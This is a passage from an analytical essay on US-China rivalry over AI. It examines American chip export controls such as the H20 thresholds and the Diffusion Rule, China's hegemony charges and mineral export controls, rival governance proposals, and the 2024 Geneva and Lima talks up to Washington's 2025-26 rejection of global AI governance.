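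For somewhat weaker data-centre chips, exporters only had to notify the bureau and wait 25 days for any objection. This rule covered chips that scored from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips that scored 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2. In both cases, the density had to be below 5.92.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. The press and analysts report that it can perform 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second.

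| | A100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit operations per second | 312 trillion | 148 trillion |
| Total processing performance | 4,992 | 2,368 |
| Chip area | 826 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Connection speed | 600 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Memory speed | up to 2.0 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| October 2022 rule | Licence needed | No licence |
| October 2023 rule | Licence needed | No licence or notification |

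The H20 scores 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is a little below the 3.2 that would have triggered the other test. It calculates at less than half the A100's speed but reads its memory about twice as fast. It is therefore poor for training large models but rather good for running them, because a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The formula does not take memory into account. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20.

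The 2023 revision also required licences for chip exports to many more countries, from which buyers might pass chips on to China. Officials would normally approve these licences unless the customer or its parent company had its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The bureau did not restrict most gaming chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, as the law firm Kelley Drye set out in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, were exempt from the main restrictions, about 120 countries faced caps, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not buy the chips,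 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

The cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million points of total processing performance from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count towards it, and companies that met security requirements could apply to exceed it. The rule also controlled exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models, but not those of open-weight models. *Advanced Compute Resources*, a Bureau of Industry and Security page for exporters, presented these measures as a way to promote the "responsible diffusion" of AI.

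The main requirements never took effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security complained that the tiers would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

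However, because a press release cannot repeal a regulation, the rule was still in the regulations in mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). After Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for a ruling, the Government Accountability Office decided that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule subject to the Congressional Review Act, the law firm Pillsbury reported. The Commerce Department formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule only on 19 November 2026, as part of a new rule on remote access to chips. It kept the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

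### Washington's reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave three reasons for the 2022 controls. It said China used advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other arms. It said China also used such computing to modernise its armed forces, by speeding up military planning and improving autonomous systems for radar, jamming and electronic warfare. It also accused China of using AI to monitor its citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

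The military concerns are worth taking seriously, although the bureau published little of its evidence. It cited supercomputing organisations it had put on the Entity List in 2015 because it believed China used their machines for nuclear explosive work. *Silicon Twist* (2022), an independent study from CSET, identified 97 AI chips in the Chinese military's public purchase records and found that American companies had designed nearly all of them.

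Human rights are a much weaker reason for these controls. The facial recognition that police use in Xinjiang needs far less computing power than a frontier model. The 2022 controls also applied to China alone, so most other repressive governments could keep buying the same chips. When the bureau added more countries in 2023, it was worried that chips would be diverted to China, not about how those governments treated their people.

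Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim on 16 September 2022. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that for advanced chips it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

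Sullivan did connect the lead to security. He wanted to stop competitors from using American technology "against us or their own people". But the size of the lead also depends on China's progress, so trying to maximise it gives officials a reason to slow China down in general. Sullivan also called export controls a "new strategic asset" that could impose costs on adversaries, and gave the example of Russia, which had invaded Ukraine that February.

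In November the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN published an opinion article by the commentator Keith Lamb that discussed the speech alongside the new American security strategy. Lamb (2022) called the strategy a "recipe for global disorder". In April 2023 Sullivan replied to this kind of criticism in a speech at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He described the controls as tailored measures on a narrow slice of technology and denied that they were a "technology blockade".

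### Beijing's case

China took its complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 12 December 2022. Its Commerce Ministry accused the United States of protectionism, saying it was overstretching the concept of national security, abusing export controls and obstructing normal trade in chips. China's case relied partly on the WTO's general ban on restricting exports by means other than duties and taxes.

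Washington replied that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security. WTO rules let a government take action it "considers necessary" for its essential security in certain circumstances, including on goods supplied directly or indirectly to a military. The United States has long held that each government may judge this for itself. A WTO panel had rejected that view in 2019. Panels rejected it again on 9 December 2022, three days before China filed its complaint, when they ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States refused to accept the tariff rulings.

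The chip controls would be easier to defend than the tariffs, since advanced chips have obvious military uses, but China had little prospect of a binding decision either way. The United States had blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019, so a government that loses a case can now leave it unresolved by appealing. China's complaint began with a request for consultations, the first stage of a case, and no panel had ruled on it by 2025. This is the best evidence for Beijing's charge of unilateralism, because Washington had claimed the right to judge its own case and had also disabled the body that might have ruled against it.

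China's Foreign Ministry made a much broader argument on 20 February 2023 in *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, a paper on American political, military, economic, technological and cultural power. Its section on technology accuses the United States of using monopoly power and technology restrictions to hold back other countries' development. The section cites the treatment of Huawei, the more than 1,000 Chinese companies on American sanctions lists, and the lobbying of the Netherlands and Japan over chip equipment.

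The paper also discusses Japan in the 1980s, when Washington used tariffs and the threat of further trade penalties to make Japan sign a semiconductor agreement. The ministry claims that Japanese companies' market share then fell from 50 percent to 10 percent. The American pressure is well documented, and Japan was an ally, so the example shows that Washington has used its power against a commercial rival that posed no military threat. But the agreement does not explain the whole decline, because South Korean competition and the rise of the personal computer, for which American companies designed the main processors, also hurt Japanese chipmakers.

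The Diffusion Rule gave Beijing a chance to speak for developing countries. On 14 January 2025 the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said AI should not become "a game for the rich countries and the wealthy", as quoted in Global Times' *AI is humanity's common asset* (2025). Guo accused Washington of sorting countries by how close they were to it and of denying developing countries the right to progress. He said its motive was "to maintain its hegemony", as translated in Mo's *China voices opposition to US new export rules* (2025). The Commerce Ministry objected that the rule extended American jurisdiction abroad and interfered with third parties' normal trade with China, according to CGTN's *China to take action to safeguard interests against U.S. AI restrictions* (2025).

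Guo was partly right, since all eighteen exempt allies were rich. But the middle tier also contained rich countries such as Switzerland, Singapore and Israel, so the rule rewarded close alliance with Washington more than wealth. Guo also said that the United States was barring "the rest" from access, but roughly 120 countries faced only a cap. Few poor countries would have wanted anything like 50,000 H100s in three years. The cap mattered more to places planning very large data centres, such as the Gulf states and Malaysia.

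Still, countries in the middle tier would have needed Washington's permission to build beyond a limit that Washington set. The Trump administration's complaint about "second-tier status" was similar to Guo's.

### Security and dominance together

Beijing usually argues as if security were a pretext for seeking dominance. But an official can pursue both aims, and American law comes close to treating them as the same thing. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 states that national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing, as the Bureau of Industry and Security noted in its 2023 rule.

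The design of the controls also makes military and civilian uses hard to separate. The controls rely on total processing performance, which measures a chip's computing power regardless of who will use it, so a Chinese hospital or university faces the same restriction as a weapons laboratory. Since few Chinese technology companies do defence work, the controls mostly affect civilian users.

American officials reply that narrower controls would not work. Once a chip is in China, they cannot easily check who is using it, and a company can buy chips for commercial work and then let the army use them. This is a reasonable argument for restricting the most powerful chips, but a less convincing one for seeking the largest possible lead, because officials should be able to say how large a lead security requires. Neither rule provided for relaxing the controls if China changed its conduct.

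The controls hurt American companies, which is evidence against a purely commercial motive. Nvidia lost sales in one of its largest markets, and Chinese customers gained a strong reason to buy from Huawei instead. One of the 43 public comments on the 2022 rule came from a member of Congress, who passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones.

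But selling chips can also serve American dominance. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended chip sales to China by saying they would get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Biden White House had been nearly as frank about other countries, calling it essential in its Diffusion Rule fact sheet that "the world's AI runs on American rails". When the Trump administration abandoned the rule, it promised to "maintain global AI dominance".

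Part of the hegemony charge is correct by the Americans' own account. Washington used its control of a technology to slow a rival, and several officials said they wanted the United States to keep its lead. Beijing has not shown that the security concerns were invented, and evidence from Chinese military purchases suggests they were not. Nor has it shown that the controls were meant to keep poor countries poor, and the 2022 and 2023 rules changed little for most of those countries.

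### What the controls did to Chinese compute

At first the controls limited China's access to compute less than their wording suggests. For a year Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. After the United States restricted those chips too, Chinese companies could still buy the H20.

Chinese companies also found other ways around the controls. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which American rules should have prevented. Chinese companies could also rent advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department moved to close this loophole only in November 2026. Companies also stockpiled,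 and the Bureau of Industry and Security defended the sudden start of the 2022 rule by arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment.

Even so, the controls hurt Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The equipment restrictions may matter more in the long run, because they limit how many good chips China can make itself.

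The loss is much harder to measure. That would require knowing how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, and smuggling makes it difficult to count even the chips they have. The gap between American and Chinese compute is also only partly due to the controls, since American companies have spent far more on data centres.

### China's own export controls

Starting in 2023, China imposed its own export controls on gallium and several other materials that chipmakers and weapons makers need, adding them one after another. It produces almost all of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips and radar, and a large share of the other materials.

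| Announced | Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium |
| October 2023 | Licences for more types of graphite, used in batteries |
| August 2024 | Licences for antimony, used in ammunition |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States |
| February 2025 | Licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium products |
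| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earth elements |
| October 2025 | More rare earths, and licences for some foreign-made goods containing them |

The Commerce Ministry justified these measures on grounds of national security and non-proliferation, and said when it introduced the early licences that they were not aimed at any particular country. But the timing suggests retaliation against the United States. The graphite announcement came three days after Washington revealed its 2023 chip rule, and the December 2024 ban came one day after another round of American chip controls. If Beijing was retaliating, it was using national security as a pretext, as it accuses Washington of doing.

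China can fairly say that American controls came before every measure in the table, and retaliation is easier to excuse than acting first. But China's licence requirements also applied to buyers in Europe and Asia who had no part in the dispute, and China had restricted mineral exports long before the chip controls. In 2014 it lost a WTO case brought by the United States, the European Union and Japan over its limits on exports of rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. China then lifted the quotas, whereas the United States rejected the WTO's 2022 rulings on steel and aluminium.

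China's measures of October 2025 are the hardest to reconcile with Beijing's criticism of the Diffusion Rule. In January the Commerce Ministry had condemned Washington for extending its jurisdiction to third countries. Nine months later the same ministry announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. It also said it would decide case by case on rare earths for making advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses. This method was very close to the American one, but it relied on China's minerals instead of American chip technology.

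In November 2025, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, Beijing suspended the October measures for a year. It also suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. But in June 2026 the Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yongqian still accused Washington of repeatedly abusing export controls "under the pretext of national security", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

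## 2023 and 2024: Rival proposals for global rules and the first talks

In 2023 each government proposed global rules for AI that reflected its complaints about the other. The US State Department published guidelines for military AI in February, and Xi Jinping announced principles for AI in general in October. Neither accepted the other's proposal, but by the end of 2024 they had co-sponsored each other's resolutions at the United Nations, held their first official talks on AI and agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

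### The American declaration on military AI

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the declaration's twelve guidelines. Under these guidelines, states should check that their military AI complies with the laws of war, have senior officials oversee the systems with the most serious consequences, test those systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off any that do not behave as intended. States should also keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons.

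The declaration does not name China or accuse anyone, so any criticism is implied. States that endorse it identify themselves as responsible, which makes a military power that does not endorse it look less responsible. An American fact sheet encouraged this reading by describing how "responsible militaries" use AI.

Washington had chosen a standard that it already claimed to meet. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, traces the guidelines to Pentagon policies, including the ethical principles adopted in 2020. The note also reports that the United States opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, although most states in the United Nations talks on the subject wanted one. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the declaration "the most backwards position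 seen from any state, in years". In the Reuters report *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, Sterling (2023) wrote that Human Rights Watch had challenged Washington to define the "appropriate levels of human judgment" it wanted for AI weapons.

The United States revised the text before other countries endorsed it. Steene and Jenks (2023) reprint the November version with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop it. The November version has ten measures and omits the nuclear guideline. It replaces the request that states publish their principles for military AI with a request that they release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures. It keeps the request for records that auditors can check, but only auditors from the state's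 own defence establishment.

These changes probably made the declaration easier to sign. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023, and 54 by the following March, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). But the declaration lets every state audit itself in private, which does little to reassure a rival, and China had not signed it.

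### Hegemony and repression at the United Nations

In The Hague, China and the United States were among more than 60 governments, by Sterling's count, that signed a separate "call to action" on responsible military AI, which was also non-binding. China's representative, Tan Jian, urged countries at the summit to "oppose seeking absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI" and to work through the United Nations. CGTN also reported China's opposition to "artificial barriers to science and technology", which extended its complaint about chip controls to a meeting on military AI.

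*Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a report from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, suggests that China stayed out of the American declaration because it did not want to limit its military options. That may be part of the reason, but the declaration limits those options very little. Tan's remarks suggest another reason. The United States wrote the text itself and then invited others to sign, while Beijing wanted governments to negotiate rules at the United Nations.

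The two governments made their broader charges on 18 July 2023, at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI. According to the verbatim record, the Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke immediately before the American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis. Zhang accused "certain developed countries" of seeking "technological hegemony", building "exclusive small clubs" and maliciously obstructing other countries' technological development. DeLaurentis did not respond to these accusations. He said that "No Member State should use AI to censor, constrain, repress or disempower people."

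Neither man named the other's country, but few listeners can have doubted which one he meant. Each framed his charge so that it would not apply to his own government. Zhang wanted every country to set up a system of AI governance suited to its own "national conditions", which would leave outsiders little standing to object to surveillance in Xinjiang. DeLaurentis condemned governments that use AI for repression, but not the companies that sell it to them, some of which are American.

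The speeches were much closer on safety. Zhang called for ways to warn of risks and respond to them, for testing throughout an AI system's life, and for humans to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". DeLaurentis described American work with AI companies on safe and trustworthy systems, and voluntary federal guidelines for managing AI risks.

### China's Global AI Governance Initiative

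Xi announced China's own proposal on 18 October 2023, one day after Washington revealed its revised chip rule. Officials must have drafted most of it earlier, but its complaint about chip controls is clear. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It calls for sharing AI under open-source terms, for equal rights to develop AI regardless of a country's "size, strength, or social system", and for discussions at the United Nations about a new international institution to govern AI.

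The initiative covers far more subjects than the American declaration but addresses military AI in much less detail. The declaration has twelve guidelines, while the initiative has one sentence asking all countries, "especially major countries", to take a "prudent and responsible attitude". It does not mention nuclear weapons, legal reviews or a chain of command, so a military could endorse it without changing its practices.

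Beijing borrowed a good deal from its critics on civilian AI. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* observes that the initiative mirrors British and American proposals on testing models and managing risks, while protecting China's sovereignty and access to AI. The initiative calls for a testing system based on risk levels and for AI that "always remains under human control".

China's conduct fell short of the initiative in at least two ways. Under the initiative, governments and developers should not discriminate by ethnicity or belief when they collect data and use AI. The police platform in Xinjiang, which served a campaign against Turkic Muslims, seems to conflict with this clause. The initiative also condemns using monopolies to disrupt supply chains, yet that summer China had begun requiring export licences for gallium, in which it has a near-monopoly.

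Beijing's proposal was more openly accusatory than the American declaration, which made it harder for the other side to sign. Washington could not have endorsed it without conceding that its own chip controls were illegitimate. Signing the American declaration would not have required Beijing to admit to anything, although it would have had to accept a text written by the United States. But the Chinese proposal was largely about countries whose main worry was getting access to AI at all, and the American declaration offered them nothing.

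### What each government signed

Both governments were more willing to sign texts that a third country had written or that avoided the main disputes. In November 2023 both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety, along with 26 other countries. The signatories acknowledged that AI might cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control, and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. China did not sign the intergovernmental statement at the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu AI, one of its leading developers, did sign company pledges there, as Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues note in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025).

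In March 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States had proposed. It promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and China was one of its 123 co-sponsors. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on closing the gap in AI between rich and poor countries, which the United States co-sponsored. Camp and Bachman report that China's ambassador publicly thanked the Americans for their "positive role".

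Both resolutions are non-binding and cover only non-military AI, and neither required the United States to sell chips to China or China to remove surveillance cameras. Still, the exchange was a real courtesy. The United States endorsed development, the central theme of Chinese AI diplomacy, and China endorsed American language on safety.

Agreement on military AI was harder to reach. At the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, governments adopted a "Blueprint for Action" that again called for human control over nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed it and China did not. AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) has a misleading headline, because the blueprint was a non-binding text on military AI in general and could not ban anything. China's refusal does not show that Beijing objected to the nuclear clause in particular.

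| Text | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Political Declaration on military AI | February 2023, revised November 2023 | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Did not endorse | Wrote it |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | March 2024 | Led | Co-sponsored |
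| AI Seoul Summit statement | May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| UN resolution on AI capacity-building | July 2024 | Co-sponsored | Led |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |

### Common ground in domestic documents

Siddiqui and colleagues compared what each country had written for readers at home. They excluded international declarations because officials write diplomatic texts to please foreigners, which makes such texts a poor guide to what governments believe.

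In April 2024 the researchers collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. Most came from government bodies, but 13 of the Chinese documents and three of the American ones came from companies. The researchers extracted 430 passages and labelled each by the risk or governance method it discussed. Two researchers separately graded how far the countries agreed on each topic, then settled their differences by discussion. They graded overlap as "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, and "weak" if most of it pointed to different understandings or emphases.

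| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and compute; liability; pilot schemes |

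The strong overlaps are mostly on subjects that were not in dispute. Two of the weak ones roughly match the main accusations: privacy corresponds to American complaints about surveillance, and controls on data and compute correspond to Chinese complaints about chips. This hints that the accusations reflect real policy differences as well as tactics, but the evidence is limited because the researchers concentrated on the stronger overlaps and did not examine the weak ones in detail. They also left out China's main privacy law because it does not deal specifically with AI, which may have made the gap on privacy look wider than it is.

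The areas of moderate overlap between the two countries' documents matter most for safety cooperation, but the shared vocabulary there can mislead. Documents from both countries call for testing models before release. Biden's 2023 executive order called for evaluating whether AI made it easier to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. A Chinese state-linked institute also tested models on hazardous chemicals, but it checked whether they produced forbidden text, which it placed in the same broad category of illegal content as gambling and pornography. A draft Chinese standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons in 2024, but a later draft omitted the reference.

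Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the governments discuss this difference directly, starting with which dangerous capabilities to test for and how to keep advanced models away from terrorists and criminals. They proposed separate talks on technical standards for ordinary commercial products, where national security would be less of an issue.

Their method has limits, some of which they acknowledge. They did not calculate how often different readers would label a passage the same way. The Chinese sample includes two draft laws by scholars, which the government had not adopted, and the American sample relies heavily on Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. More fundamentally, a policy document cannot show whether officials carry it out, how much they would give up for it or whether they trust the other government to do the same. The documents still give a fair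 picture of the two countries' stated positions in spring 2024, a few weeks before their officials met.

### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed to hold government talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, the head of the Foreign Ministry's North American department, led the Chinese one.

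Neither government announced any agreement. Each published its own summary of the meeting, which described the discussion as constructive and left out the other side's complaint. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) said the United States had "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese summary, which Geopolitechs translated, reported a "stern stance" against American "restrictions and pressure" on AI and repeated that the United Nations should take the leading role in governing the technology.

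The Chinese complaint was the clearer of the two. It evidently referred to the public chip controls and implied that the United States should lift them. Keaten and Chan (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, that Watson did not explain what misuse she meant. She could have meant surveillance, disinformation, hacking or military use. American officials may have been more specific during the talks, but the public charge identified no act that Beijing could deny, explain or stop.

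In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Carnegie Endowment researcher Singer (2026) argues that the two sides wanted to discuss different things. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. Singer also writes that in 2024 Washington rejected a trade of "chips for safety", in which it would have eased the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

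The published lists of participants support only part of this. A diplomat did lead the Chinese delegation, but it also included officials from the science and industry ministries and from the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates generative AI in China. The American delegation included the Commerce Department, which housed the new AI Safety Institute and the office that runs the chip controls. The lists omit most participants' names, so Singer may be right about their expertise. The difference in aims is easier to confirm because it appears in the readouts.

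Beijing had good reason to raise export controls at talks on AI. They were the American AI policy that affected China most, and the Chinese government had called them irresponsible for more than a year. Washington also had good reason to refuse, since a government that believes advanced chips strengthen a rival's army will not sell them in exchange for promises it cannot check. As a result, the Americans had not come to discuss the one thing China wanted from the talks.

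The Geneva talks produced no agreement, but the White House had announced beforehand only that the two governments would "exchange views" on the risks of advanced AI, and they did. It was more disappointing that no second round followed for two years, even though the American readout had stressed the need to keep lines of communication open.

### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's readout contained nearly the same sentence. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before.

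The Lima statement mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the United States had made a broader commitment two years earlier. In August 2022 it joined Britain and France in promising to maintain human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

That difference could matter in a crisis. Suppose an AI system analyses satellite data and wrongly reports incoming missiles, and a president with ten minutes to respond believes the report and orders a strike. This would be consistent with the Lima statement, because a human made the decision. Under the 2022 promise, there would at least be a question of whether people had enough control over the warning, because it informed the decision. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, finds in *Advancing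 governance at the nexus* (2025) that governments' approaches to AI in nuclear command have all centred on keeping a "human in the loop". The Lima statement was a narrow version of this approach. Camp and Bachman describe it as an agreement to avoid giving AI control of "nuclear weapons systems", which is broader than what the presidents said.

The AI passages also show some bargaining over wording. The nuclear sentence came from a position that American officials had been urging on China for months. According to the American readout, the presidents wanted countries to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", a phrase very close to the one in China's 2023 initiative. China's first readout omitted this point and the reference to AI risks, but its Foreign Ministry included both the next day in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

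The presidents still accused each other when they met in Lima. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints both governments' accounts in full. Xi told Biden that the United States should not "overstretch the national security concept" or use it as a pretext to contain other countries, and dismissed the "irrational claim" that China was behind cyberattacks. Biden complained of Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure and of Chinese support for Russia's defence industry. He also said that the United States would keep preventing others from using its advanced technology against it. These charges were more numerous and more specific than those in the Geneva readouts.

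### Why Lima produced an agreement and Geneva did not

The two presidents probably agreed on the nuclear statement because it required little of either government. Neither had to sell chips, change a surveillance system or let in an inspector. Neither had publicly proposed to let a machine decide on nuclear war, so the statement probably ruled out nothing that either was planning. Both countries would also suffer if a machine started a nuclear war by mistake, whereas most of the other subjects they argued about involved no such shared danger.

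The pledge was easy to make, but that cannot fully explain why the two countries agreed to it in November, because the same idea was already available in May. Something other than the subject must have changed in between. Camp and Bachman report that an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make the pledge just before the Geneva talks, and that Washington hoped it might be an early result of the talks.

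One likely difference between the two meetings was the participants' authority. Neither government listed its defence ministry or armed forces among the participants in Geneva, and a head of department in the Chinese Foreign Ministry could not commit the country on nuclear weapons, as Xi, who also chairs the Central Military Commission, could. The six months between the meetings also gave officials time to agree on wording, and Sullivan raised AI safety with Xi in Beijing that August. The narrower wording may have helped too. Two months before China accepted the Lima sentence, it had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which used the broader language of 2022. But the blueprint covered many other subjects, so China's refusal does not show which words it disliked.

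The reasons for the timing are harder to judge. Biden had two months left in office and wanted a final achievement. Xi may have wanted to establish a position for the incoming Trump administration, since he used the meeting to stress stability during the transition. Or he may have seen little harm in obliging a departing president.

The two meetings differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. The Geneva talks may also have helped to prepare the Lima statement, in which case it would be wrong to count Geneva as a failure and Lima as a success. But Lima does disprove the strongest version of the worry about accusations, that the two governments cannot agree on AI safety while publicly blaming each other. They did both there, in the same meeting and in the same published accounts.

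The accusations may still have done harm. Without them, the two governments might have held a second round of talks in 2024 or agreed to something that demanded more of them. The dispute over chips clearly took up part of the Geneva agenda, but the obstacle there was the US export controls themselves, and describing them more politely would not have given Beijing what it wanted.

The agreement was also a weak form of safety cooperation. It set a limit on both countries' use of AI, but neither readout mentions a way to check compliance, a definition of human control or a further meeting to work these out.

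## 2025 and 2026: Washington rejects global rules and Beijing promotes them

The United States co-sponsored China's UN resolution on AI in July 2024, but in September 2025 the Trump administration told the Security Council that it rejected global governance of AI. China kept calling for global rules, and in July 2026 it founded an international AI organisation in Shanghai. Chinese officials present this contrast as evidence that China is the responsible power. American officials answer that global rules would help authoritarian governments and slow down useful AI.

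### The Paris refusal

Vice President JD Vance set out the new American position at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He was also suspicious of large companies that ask for safety rules, because such rules can protect them from smaller competitors.

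Vance attacked China without naming it. He said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies, intelligence services and surveillance. He warned other governments against buying cheap, subsidised technology from such regimes, and gave security cameras and 5G equipment as examples.

About 60 signatories, including China, India and the European Union, then endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

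The refusal is weaker evidence of irresponsibility than it looks, because the statement was non-binding and treated severe risks so lightly that many safety researchers disliked it too. China gave up very little by signing it. Vance's speech is more revealing, because he treated safety mainly as an obstacle, whereas American officials had put it at the centre of their AI diplomacy a year earlier.

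### Washington at the United Nations

On 23 July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which includes a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The plan says that the UN, the G7, the International Telecommunication Union and others have too often promoted burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct. It also accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

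The accusation about standards has some basis. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing standards for facial recognition and video monitoring at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose standards many developing countries adopt as policy. The complaints about regulation apply at least as much to America's European allies. The plan told American diplomats to argue harder inside these international bodies rather than leave them.

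Kratsios went further at the Security Council on 24 September. He said the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI".

Proposals that fit this description are hard to find. A month earlier the General Assembly had created a scientific panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the panel as 40 experts who provide independent scientific assessments. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can give orders to governments or companies. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

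The administration supported some international action. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons. In February 2026 the United States and China both endorsed the declaration of an AI summit in New Delhi, which was again non-binding. The administration seems to object specifically to international bodies that might gain authority over American developers.

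### China's action plan and Xi's speech

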